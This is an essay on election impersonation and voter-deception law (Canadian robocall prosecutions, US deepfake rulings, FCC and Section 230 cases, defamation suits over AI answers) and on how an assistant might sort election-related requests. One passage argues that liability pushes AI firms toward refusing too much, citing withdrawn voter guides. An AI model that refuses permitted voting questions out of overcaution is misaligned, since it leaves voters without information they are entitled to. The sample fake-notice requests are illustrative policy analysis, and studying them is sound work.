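On the morning of Canada's federal election in May 2011, about 6,700 automated calls went out, mostly to numbers in Guelph, Ontario. *What we learned*, a page by Green Party politician Elizabeth May, reproduces the message from a Federal Court judgment. The recording said it was an automated message from Elections Canada, the agency that runs federal elections, and that "Due to a projected increase in poll turnout your voting location has been changed." It then gave a new address and a hotline number and apologized for any inconvenience. Elections Canada had not made the calls, and no polling place had moved.

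The wording alone would not have shown that the calls were fake, because a genuine notice of a change could have used almost the same script, including the apology. The calls both deceived voters and impersonated the agency, whose name gave voters a reason to follow the instruction without checking it.

According to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Sentence in R. v. Sona* (2014), prosecutors charged Michael Sona, who had been communications director for the local Conservative campaign, with "wilfully preventing or endeavouring to prevent" an elector from voting. They did not charge him with impersonation, and the offence did not depend on whose name the callers used. It also covered attempts and, unlike Section 241, the American conspiracy law used unsuccessfully against Douglass Mackey, did not require an agreement with anyone else.

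A court found Sona guilty in August 2014, and in November Judge Gary Hearn sentenced him to nine months in prison and a year of probation. Hearn spoke of a "callous and blatant disregard" for the right to vote, according to Radio Canada International's *Man jailed for "affront to the electoral process"* (2014), which described Sona as the first person in Canada to be sentenced to jail for breaking its elections law. Sona appealed the sentence, and prosecutors asked for 20 months instead. The appeal court dismissed both requests, according to CTV News' *Appeal court upholds ex-Tory staffer's sentence in robocalls case*.

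The case is a clear precedent on the conduct, but it settled less about who was responsible. The trial judge believed Sona had not acted alone, yet according to May, prosecutors charged no one else.

### Canada's bans on posing as election officials

Parliament created a specific offense in June 2014, two months before the verdict. The Government of Canada's *Impersonation* (2014) made it a crime to falsely represent oneself, with intent to mislead, as the Chief Electoral Officer, other election staff, a candidate, or someone authorized to act for a candidate or party. Parliament added an exception for parody and satire in 2018.

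On June 18, 2026, Canada extended the offense to AI-made imitations. The amended *Canada Elections Act* (Government of Canada, 2000) now covers anyone who, with intent to mislead, creates an image of a listed person that viewers are likely to mistake for a real one. It treats imitated voices the same way, along with recordings that falsely represent what the person said. The list now also includes party leaders and people who are only seeking a nomination. Creating such material, causing someone else to create it, and distributing it are all offenses. A person who generates a fake clip of the Chief Electoral Officer to mislead voters may have committed the crime before sending it to anyone.

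A neighboring section of the *Canada Elections Act* covers material, such as a forged letter or website, that is falsely presented as coming from an election authority, party or candidate. The section applies only if the publisher intends the public to believe that the named office or person authorized the material. In deciding this, a court may consider whether the material used a distinctive logo, username or domain name, or a person's name, voice, image or signature.

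The Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026) also added a ban on voter deception, which applies even to someone writing under their own name. It covers knowingly false or misleading statements about who may vote, how to register, and where, when or how to vote, as well as false statements about the count and the results. The speaker must intend to affect the results or disrupt the election. These offenses also apply to conduct outside Canada.

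The two impersonation sections protect parody only if the accused can show that the material was "manifestly" parody or satire. The ban on false statements has no such clause, although the government's *Strong and Free Elections Act* backgrounder says it will not cover parody or satire. Someone who posted the wrong election date as a joke would have to argue that they lacked the required intent.

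### AI-made likenesses of candidates

American states have concentrated on deepfakes, meaning AI-made images, video or audio realistic enough to pass for real. By October 2026, about 31 states regulated political deepfakes and at least 28 required labels of some kind, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures reported by Axios (Walker, 2026, *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*). The leading court cases both involve Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan."

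In July 2024, Kohls posted a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris that used an AI imitation of her voice. The imitation Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire." Kohls had labeled the video as parody, but California Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it, and on September 17 he signed two bills on election deepfakes. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, says in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that it filed suit within minutes.

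One of the laws, AB 2839, applied to anyone who knowingly and with malice distributed deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election, and in some cases for 60 days afterward, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. The content had to look authentic to a reasonable person and be likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. The law also covered fake depictions of election officials and voting equipment if they were likely to undermine confidence in the outcome. Parody was legal only with a label, and anyone who received the deceptive content could sue for damages.

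Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California provisionally blocked AB 2839 in October 2024. On August 29, 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, he held the entire law unconstitutional and granted a permanent injunction, which according to the Institute protects the people and companies that had sued.

The other law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates. Mendez had struck it down earlier that August (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). The challengers relied on Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and the Ninth Circuit had both sides' main briefs by March 2026.

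Minnesota's law has lasted longer, mainly because courts have not ruled on whether it is constitutional. The law makes it a crime to knowingly distribute deceptive synthetic media to influence voters within 90 days of an election, according to AI for Lawyers' *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*. Kohls and a state representative, Mary Franson, sued in September 2024. The trial judge found that Kohls had no standing to seek an early injunction, because the law did not cover clearly labeled parody and so did not threaten him. In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit agreed that Franson could not have one either, because she had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)).

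X Corp., which owns the social network X, brought its own case. In July 2025, the court put X's constitutional claims on hold until the Kohls appeal ended but let its Section 230 claim continue, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). Weld reported that the judge soon refused X an early victory on that claim because X had not shown that the law could harm it (*Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025).

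Minnesota could still enforce its deepfake ban in early 2026. The Eighth Circuit's August 2026 decision on the state's voter-deception law makes the ban look weaker, because the ban punishes distribution and also does not require proof that anyone relied on the deepfake.

### Why these laws do worse than bans on lies about voting

California's lawyers compared AB 2839 with laws against fraud and defamation, but Mendez found that it went well beyond both. Fraud law requires that someone relied on the false content and was injured, while AB 2839 required only that the content was likely to do harm. AB 2839 also covered harm to candidates' "electoral prospects" as well as their reputations, and he considered harm to electoral prospects too vague.

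A ban on giving voters false polling places deals with statements that are either right or wrong. But to decide whether a video is likely to hurt a candidate's chances, officials have to predict how voters will respond to it, and they may be judging their own party's opponents. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, California could not say whether Kohls's video, which had prompted Newsom's complaint, broke the law.

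AB 2839 could also make a deepfake illegal if it made a candidate look corrupt, but not if it made the same candidate look heroic. Mendez called this viewpoint discrimination, which courts treat as an especially serious First Amendment problem. A ban on false election dates does not favor one viewpoint over another in this way.

Another difference is how easily someone can repair the damage. A candidate can deny having said something, and reporters can check. A voter who learns at 9 p.m. that the polling place never moved can do nothing about it. Mendez faulted California for turning to censorship when it could have relied on fact-checking and replies. But a convincing fake of a candidate that appears the night before an election may be impossible to answer in time. Corrections can also sometimes stop a lie about voting, as when nearly everyone who tried to "vote" for Hillary Clinton by text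 received an automatic reply correcting the lie.

In *Alvarez*, Breyer thought a political lie was more likely than most lies to change what people do, but that prosecuting it was also more dangerous, because a prosecution can itself change an election and officials can choose whom to charge. He noted, without taking a position on them, that lower courts had upheld some narrow laws in politics. One court had upheld a Michigan ban on campaign material that falsely claimed a candidate was the incumbent, and another had applied trademark law to a political group that used another group's name. Both cases concerned false claims about who someone was, not unflattering portrayals of an opponent.

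Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but AB 2839 failed because a less restrictive law could have served that interest. A state that banned only fake recordings of election officials giving false voting instructions, knowingly made to keep people from voting, would have a much better case. AB 2839 did not clearly cover such recordings, because its section on election officials concerned confidence in the outcome, which a fake clerk giving the wrong address may not affect.

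### A federal bill and a Brazilian rule

Congress has not set a national standard. OpenAI supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, S. 1213, which would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates in connection with federal election activity. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

If it does pass, courts will probably have to consider many of the questions that Mendez considered. It would also do little about false voting instructions, because it protects candidates, not election offices. It would not cover a recording that uses a county clerk's cloned voice to announce a new polling place.

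Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, which writes binding campaign rules, adopted a much stricter approach in 2024. Campaigns must disclose when they use chatbots or avatars to communicate with voters, and may not use them to simulate a conversation with a candidate or any other real person. A campaign's chatbot may explain the candidate's health policy, for example, but may not answer as the candidate.

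The American and Canadian laws mostly concern people who mislead others about a candidate, while the Brazilian ban applies even when the candidate agrees to the imitation or voters know they are talking to software. In the United States, a similar ban would restrict a candidate's own political speech and seems unlikely to survive in court after *Kohls v. Bonta*.

### What turns an imitation into an offense

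Imitating an official is riskier than imitating a candidate, because an election official can tell people where to vote and they have good reason to comply. Candidates have no such power, so most fakes of them affect opinions. Canada gives election officials and candidates the same protection from impersonation. In the United States, the ban on posing as a federal officer is secure, but the bans on candidate deepfakes are in doubt.

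Courts and legislatures also ask whether the audience is supposed to believe the imitation. Canada's laws take into account both the maker's intent and whether people are likely to mistake an image or voice for the real one. An election office could train poll workers with a realistic fake call from its own director. The voice might fool anyone who heard it without an explanation, but the office would not intend to mislead.

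Impersonation is worse when it includes a request to act. The defendants in *Lepowitch* wanted information, and the Guelph calls sent voters across town. Bans on candidate deepfakes usually don't require such a request. Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Wisconsin, sent her opponent a cease-and-desist letter in 2026 over an AI-made video in which she appeared to say she wanted to take advantage of corruption. As Walker describes it, the video damaged her reputation if people believed it, but it did not tell anyone to do anything.

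Parody protects a speaker when the audience can recognize it as parody, but people disagree about when an audience can. In September 2026, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a criminal complaint about AI-generated ads from the incumbent, Dan Patrick. The ads showed her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas." Patrick's campaign removed the ads but called them "obvious parody." The pun supports that description, but a viewer who glanced at the picture could have missed it and believed Goodwin wore the shirt.

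A label can settle the question, but it has drawbacks. Kohls's lawyers said the disclaimer California required was too large to fit on his videos, and Mendez thought that forcing comedians to announce the joke would ruin it. Labels also don't prevent every harm. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that these ads can be effective even when viewers know they are fake.

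The parody defense is weakest for false voting instructions. Kohls's video had Harris say things that no candidate would say in a campaign ad, so viewers could tell from the exaggeration that it was a joke. The Guelph call included a street address, an apology and an ordinary reason for the change. Even if its author had called it satire, voters could not have known that from the call.

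## What the cases mean for an assistant and its maker

The 2011 robocall in Guelph sent voters who believed it to the wrong polling place. A wrong address from an AI assistant has the same effect, but the law treats the two sources very differently.

The cases so far were mostly about people who knew a statement was false or who set out to mislead or frighten voters. An assistant that gives the wrong registration deadline by mistake does neither, so the laws used in those cases don't cover it.

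AI companies know in a general way that their assistants make mistakes. The day before the 2026 midterms, NPR published *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), which reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. But a company can know that some answers are wrong without knowing which ones, and without wanting anyone to miss an election. Even a company that ignored a complaint about one false deadline would probably be guilty of carelessness, not voter deception.

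An assistant's mistake comes closer to voter intimidation when it wrongly tells someone on parole that voting would be a felony. That answer could keep the person from voting, as the Wohl and Burkman robocalls were meant to do. But under the test from the robocall case, the answer would be intimidation only if a reasonable recipient would take it as a threat intended to deter voting, and most people would take it as legal advice.

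### When a user deceives others with the assistant's help

A user who asks an assistant for a fake polling-place notice and sends it to voters is as guilty as someone who wrote the notice by hand. It is less certain whether the company that supplied the tool is also responsible. The closest precedents concern the companies that carried Steve Kramer's fake Biden calls.

Lingo Telecom, a Texas phone company, put 3,978 of the 9,581 calls onto the network. American phone companies must digitally sign calls to show how much they know about the caller. An "A" means the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's connection to the displayed number. A "B" means it knows the customer but has not verified the number, and a "C" means it has no relationship with whoever started the call. Lingo gave all 3,978 calls an A, although the displayed number belonged to someone who had nothing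 to do with the calls.

The FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024) explains how this happened. Lingo's customer, Life Corporation, had certified that it would identify its own clients and had checked their numbers. Lingo relied on that promise, its earlier research into Life and 16 years of Life's calling patterns. It did nothing more to find out whether Life's client could legitimately use the number. The FCC (2024) proposed a $2 million fine in May, saying the wrong rating had made other phone companies less likely to catch the calls. In August it settled for $1 million.

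Lingo also accepted three years of compliance duties, none of which requires it to listen to the calls. It may now give an A only to calls from numbers that Lingo itself assigned to the caller. It must check the names and addresses of certain customers against official records or similar documents, and confirm that no court or regulator has ruled against them over robocalls. It may not take payment in cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency.

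Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting Corporation, which both had Kramer as a client, agreed to check the content of calls to settle the League of Women Voters' lawsuit. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025) makes their agreement enforceable like any other court order. The companies acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters." They must train staff to recognize deceptive messages, keep a signed statement for every caller ID, and have an employee review each recording before the calls go out. If the employee finds a false number or an intimidating message, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund, stop working with the client and alert the authorities.

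This reasoning applies only partly to a model's maker. The FCC punished Lingo under a rule for phone companies for its own inaccurate statement, the A rating. An AI company makes no comparable statement when its model drafts a message, though it would if it certified a cloned voice as a genuine recording. The League's lawsuit did not target the maker of the voice-cloning software either. The League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025) says that the complaint named Kramer and three companies, and CyberScoop reported that the third was Lingo.

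Life and Voice Broadcasting were also better able than an assistant's maker to spot the deception, because they handled the finished recording and the phone number that recipients would see. The maker sees only a request for a message from Michigan's Secretary of State, and that request might come from the Secretary's own press office.

Some of the duties would still suit an AI company that sells voice cloning or bulk messaging to campaigns. It could verify its customers' identities, as Lingo must, and have someone review election messages before they go out. But neither settlement includes a court's finding that the companies broke the law, so the settlements are better evidence of what regulators and plaintiffs may ask of a company than of what the law already requires.

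### Whether Section 230 covers text that a model writes

An AI company sued over a false voting answer might invoke Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider." A Facebook user who posts a false election date is such a provider, but it is less clear that another provider exists when ChatGPT writes the date.

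Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks it does not protect AI companies. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* describes a Supreme Court argument in which Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same. The case against protection is strongest when the model invented the false statement, because then nobody else provided it.

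Data-privacy lawyer Collin Walke, however, told Fortune (2025) that courts tend to extend Section 230 as far as they can, and that some have asked only whether an algorithm was "content neutral." Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny AI companies that protection, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

On March 24, 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg ruled in two cases about scam advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Facebook. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, and Seeborg held that Section 230 barred their claims. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images. Seeborg rejected the Section 230 defense in that case because the language was "still the creation of Meta" even if the scammers had inspired it.

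In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, law professor Goldman (2026) suggests that *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 covers a model's output when it repeats existing material word for word, but not when it is new. On that reading, a company could not easily blame anyone else for a voting deadline that its model guessed. If the assistant had quoted a wrong date from a county website, the company could say that the county had provided it.

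Applying different law, the Regional Court of Munich in Germany held Google directly responsible for AI Overviews that falsely tied two publishers to scams. Techdirt reports that the court considered the summaries Google's own content and found that they drew connections found in none of the linked sources. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

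A plaintiff who overcomes Section 230 can still lose. Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* in June because a federal securities statute barred the plaintiffs' state-law claims. Someone suing over a fake polling-place notice would also need to find a law that the AI company had broken, and most voter-deception laws require knowledge.

Seeborg's March ruling may worry AI companies. Meta said that software, not people, had reviewed the ads. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use software and so could not claim ignorance of what was happening. Goldman finds this a superficial answer to the hard question of when a machine "knows" something. But if other courts adopted his reasoning, a company whose model wrote an obviously fake election notice would find it harder to claim that it didn't know.

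### When the assistant misinforms the user

The best-known American rulings on false AI answers are about defamation. Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Goldman sets out the court's three reasons in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

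A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI had warned him repeatedly that ChatGPT makes mistakes. AEI notes that ChatGPT had also told him it could not open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the lawsuit was filed. He knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and the court did not accept that releasing a product that sometimes makes mistakes is negligent in itself. Third, he admitted he had suffered no actual damages. Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it reveals little about stronger ones. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have a stronger case. The company says customers canceled contracts after Google's AI Overview falsely stated that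 the state's attorney general had sued it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*.

A voter who missed a deadline would be in a stronger position than Walters in some respects, because the voter believed the answer and lost something as a result. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI also suggested in the case that ChatGPT's outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really be considered fact. That would be hard to maintain about a registration deadline that ChatGPT took from Democracy Works, since OpenAI uses that data to get the date right.

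But defamation law protects the person a false statement is about, not the voter who received it. The voter would have to claim something like negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. American courts usually use that rule to compensate people for lost money, and a missed vote has no price. Kramer's victims could collect damages without a financial loss because statutes set the amounts. The Florida pastor in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* says an answer to his own question misled him too, but he says he delayed medical care and suffered a pulmonary embolism, which a court can more easily put a value on.

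Disclaimers may also protect companies less than *Walters* suggests. In the Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), an activist sued over 22 AI-generated statements, including invented accusations of rape and a fictitious criminal record. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, citing its warnings to users. Judge Adams refused in July 2026 because the court, unlike the one in *Walters*, did not yet have evidence of what the warnings said, how prominent they were or who had seen them.

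Starbuck also says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams held that the letters could help prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the risk. This was a very early ruling, and the standard was low. The court even assumed that Google's chatbot had given false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, a claim that came from the chatbot's own output.

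The two cases give companies a reason to prefer specific warnings on voting answers and to correct errors quickly. A warning such as "This deadline may have changed since my information ends" gives the voter a reason to doubt a particular answer, which a line under every reply saying that AI can make mistakes does not do. Once a county clerk has reported a wrong deadline, the company will find it hard to argue that the next voter's wrong answer was unforeseeable.

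### When an organization's own chatbot is wrong

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) held an airline responsible for false information its chatbot gave a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot on the airline's website said he could book a flight and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterward. The airline's policy did not allow that. When Moffatt sought the refund, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected that argument, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

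The chatbot's answer included a link to the page with the correct policy. The tribunal held that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. The decision does not bind American courts, but an operator should not assume that a link to the right rule will excuse a wrong answer.

New York City's MyCity chatbot shows how the same problem can arise in government. The city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners. In March 2024 the news organization The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in New York. The city kept the chatbot online despite the errors. MyCity was not built to answer voting questions, but a county could easily put a similar chatbot on its election website.

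A voter misled by a county chatbot might have trouble winning damages, because American governments have immunities that airlines lack, but might have a better chance of getting a ballot counted. In *Griffin v. Burns* (1978), a federal appeals court upheld an order for a new primary in Providence, Rhode Island, after officials invited people to vote absentee and a state court threw out their ballots. Those voters had relied on the state's own instructions, and a voter misled by ChatGPT could not claim that.

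### Warnings to voters and bills in the states

New York Attorney General Letitia James has addressed chatbots' answers about voting mainly by warning voters. Her office tested several chatbots in 2024 and found that they often got voting questions wrong. It then warned that people could lose their chance to vote in an alert carried in Long Island Life & Politics' *AG Warns Voters of Using AI Chatbots for Election Information*. ConsumerAffairs reported that attorneys general elsewhere had issued similar warnings about election information.

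James updated the guidance in October 2026. *New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing* (2026) lists the problems her office cited: information for the wrong city or state, incorrect deadlines and false voting requirements. The guidance tells voters to check with the state or their county board, and invites complaints about AI-made images, audio and video that lack the label New York requires on political communications. That requirement does not cover a text answer with the wrong deadline.

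The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced by state legislators in 2026. One of the broadest proposals is a New Jersey bill that would impose strict liability on chatbot providers, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. Plaintiffs would then not have to prove carelessness, whereas Walters lost partly because he could not prove it.

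### Whether new liability would help voters

The case for new liability is that current law gives companies little financial reason to get voting answers right. A voter who gets the wrong date usually finds out too late to fix the mistake and has no obvious claim. The company, unlike the voter, could have bought better data or tested its answers. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues more generally that companies should answer for the harm their chatbots cause.

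The main objection is that a company can avoid liability for wrong answers by not answering. Amazon withdrew Alexa's voter guides and Google switched to lists of links, both without a new liability law. A voter who gets a refusal instead of the correct deadline also loses something, but nobody can sue over that. Companies that are liable for mistakes but not for refusals will tend to refuse too much.

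Lawsuits are also expensive for companies that eventually win. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer) discusses a possible wave of costly litigation. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection, which makes it harder to end a lawsuit early (Cope 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). Large companies can absorb those costs more easily than a nonprofit that builds a voting assistant for one state.

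Strict liability for every wrong answer therefore seems unwise. The Georgia court made a similar point in *Walters*, reasoning that a developer could not operate a model like ChatGPT at all if it were liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. A narrower rule could penalize companies that answer voting questions without consulting current official data, or that fail to correct an error within a set time after an election office reports it. It could also protect a company that accurately repeated the official information available that day. Lawmakers could limit claims to voters who relied on a wrong answer and lost their chance to vote, which would avoid one of the faults the Eighth Circuit found in Minnesota's voter-deception law.

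Such a rule would still leave some voters without help. If the company had used official data and made an honest mistake, anyone who received the wrong deadline before the election office reported the error would have no claim. In the last days before an election, even a prompt correction could come too late for many others.

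## Sorting a request before responding

An assistant has to respond before anyone has sent a message, often with only a sentence or two to go on. Courts judge a message after it is sent, and can use emails, witnesses and phone records to work out what the sender meant. An assistant can sort most requests by asking six questions in order. Developers and operators can build these questions into an assistant, and evaluators can apply them to its answers.

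1. Is the user asking for a fact, or for something to show other people? Someone who wants a fact for their own use needs a correct answer, so the assistant can stop sorting once it has checked the fact. A notice, speech, recording or image for other people needs the remaining questions too.

2. Does the output state voting logistics, and are they true? The assistant should check dates, places and rules against an authoritative source before it puts them in a message. If the user has the wrong deadline, it should supply the right one, because a volunteer copying last year's flyer is a likelier explanation than a plot. If the user has said that the information is false, the assistant should not present it as true. Some changes are too recent or too local to check.

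3. Does the output claim an official's authority? "Your polling place has moved" is a tip when it comes from a neighbor and an instruction when it comes from the county clerk. The assistant therefore needs better evidence that a message in the clerk's name is true. A news summary that merely mentions the clerk makes no such claim.

4. Would a recipient take it as genuine? The recipient has not seen the conversation and may see only part of the output. A robocall script on a page fools few people, but the same words in a cloned voice could fool many. If nobody would be misled, the assistant can usually help with the imitation.

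5. Is there consent, or evident parody? Press secretaries write in their bosses' names every day, with permission. Parody needs no permission if the audience can see the joke in the output itself. But neither consent nor a joke makes a wrong address or date safe to send.

6. How widely could it spread? Five thousand text messages call for more checking than one letter, and perhaps for a person's approval before they go out. A small audience doesn't excuse a lie, though. A false notice taped to one school door can turn away a whole precinct.

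### What the companies' rules cover

The procedure also has to fit the rules of whichever company supplies the model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, apply to users and prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities." Demobilization means discouraging people from voting.

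OpenAI does not define impersonation there, but the word appears in a passage about manipulating and deceiving people, so it probably doesn't cover a student who practices debating an imitation senator. The rule on likenesses is more specific. It prohibits using someone's photorealistic image or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity." A user who doesn't intend to deceive anyone could still break that rule if the audience might be fooled.

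OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines the political campaigning it bans narrowly, as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to help draft a speech that a person will deliver, although a literal reading of the ban would cover every stump speech. The campaign may not use ChatGPT to create campaign emails, texts or robocalls, or to run a public chatbot. Messages tailored to particular groups of voters are banned even if a person reviews them first.

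Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, noticed that OpenAI's description of its ban on campaigning is narrower than the ban itself. The description is the better guide for sorting requests because it explains what OpenAI means by "campaigning". A county's registration reminder would not count as campaigning under that description, however many people received it, because the reminder is neutral.

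OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which governs the model rather than its users, allowed the model to write a persuasive speech for a candidate if it was aimed at a broad audience, but not a letter playing on one neighbor's insecurities or posts meant to stir up a particular age group. OpenAI left spam and scams mainly to other safeguards, because those violations concern "how content is used after it is generated." A fake polling-place notice is hard to judge for the same reason.

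OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, five days before the midterms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users fundamentally the same. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully," covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend. Mowshowitz's main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

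Google's rule on impersonation depends more on the user's purpose. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids users to impersonate an individual "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive." A fake notice from a county office might not name an individual, but Google separately bans misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes" that are intended to deceive. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses. OpenAI's usage policies contain no such general exception, though the company can approve particular partners for otherwise prohibited uses.

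Anthropic's usage policy forbids political content designed to mislead voters, including synthetic media of political figures. It also forbids automated messages to voters at scale that hide their artificial origin. Ordinary campaign writing seems to be acceptable, because Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* describes a test of Claude that counts requests to create campaign content as legitimate. Claude can write a campaign speech or a robocall script, but Bernard notes that Anthropic does not provide models that generate images, video or audio.

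Claude's constitution, like the Model Spec, concerns the model's own conduct. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Bernard connects the constitution to Anthropic's aim of treating different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigor. For sorting requests, this means a parody of a Republican governor should get the same treatment as a parody of a Democratic one.

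Meta and xAI offer less guidance. Bernard found that the acceptable use policy for Llama, Meta's family of models, prohibits the "creation or promotion of disinformation," but that Meta's 2026 elections statement gave no information about safeguards for Llama or the Meta AI assistant. As of June 2026, xAI had no clear elections policies. An operator that builds a voting assistant on either company's models will have to write most of the election rules itself.

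Rules for users can also influence how a model behaves. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how developers filter training data and train models to refuse requests that their policies prohibit. Companies also enforce these rules after training. Google, for example, uses automated systems and human review to look for misuse, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. Still, a user who lies to get a convincing notice may break the usage policy while the model behaves as its developer intended. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI treated a similar case, a shoplifter who asks for theft-prevention tips, as human misuse rather than misbehavior by the AI.

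### Eight sample requests

The table shows how the questions apply to eight requests.

| Request | Who would see the output | Voting logistics | Official authority | Taken as genuine? | Consent or parody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration deadline | The user | Must be true | No | Yes | Not needed |
| Governor's parody speech | Anyone online | None | Governor's name | Not if the joke is obvious | Parody |
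| Clerk's staff drafting a real notice | Voters in a precinct | True, but perhaps unpublished | Yes | Yes | Claimed by the user |
| Fake notice of a moved polling place | Voters in a precinct | False | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Teacher's example of a deceptive flyer | A class, unless someone shares it | False | Yes | Depends on the design | Neither |
| Translation of an official notice | Readers of another language | True if the original is | Yes | Yes | Usually the office's consent |
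| Rehearsal debate with a senator | The user | Usually none | Senator's name | No | Not needed |
| Novel containing a false robocall | Readers of the book | False | Yes, within the story | Not within the book | Fiction |

The question about the registration deadline needs only a correct answer. The request for a fake notice is also easy to sort if the user admits the notice is fake. Suppose someone writes, "Say Precinct 4 now votes at the high school. It doesn't, but I want those people to miss the election." The assistant should refuse, and it can offer to write a notice with the correct polling place. OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's rules all prohibit the request as the user described it.

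The assistant can write a parody speech in which the governor proposes replacing the legislature with geese, because readers will see that it is a joke and it contains no information about when, where or how to vote. An audio version in the governor's cloned voice is riskier, because someone could share a ten-second clip that sounds serious and leaves out the joke. If the script includes a line telling people to vote on Wednesday, the assistant should omit that line.

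The assistant can help with the rehearsal debate because the user knows that the senator's answers come from a machine, so the imitation is not impersonation. This changes if the user then asks for the best lines as a set of quotations to post online, because readers might believe the senator had said them.

The assistant can write the novelist a robocall with a false election date, because readers will meet it as part of the plot. A fictional county and a character who discovers the lie make the scene harder to misuse. But if the user asks for the call alone, as an audio file with a real county's name and this year's election date, it would work as a real robocall. The assistant should keep the call within the scene or change the details that would make it work outside the book.

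Translating a genuine notice helps voters who might otherwise miss the information. The main danger is a mistranslation, such as turning "postmarked by" into "received by." If a date in the original conflicts with the election office's website, the assistant should point out the conflict rather than silently correct the date, since the website could be out of date.

The 2025 Model Spec allowed limited transformations, including translation, of some material that the model would not have written itself. OpenAI reasoned that this added little risk because the user already had the material and could translate it with many other tools. That reasoning is weaker when the user has admitted that a notice is false, because a translation can deceive people who could not have read the original. Douglass Mackey, for example, posted one of his vote-by-text images in Spanish. The exception also did not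 override OpenAI's other policies, so the assistant should refuse to translate the false notice for distribution.

### Should the assistant judge the output or the user's purpose?

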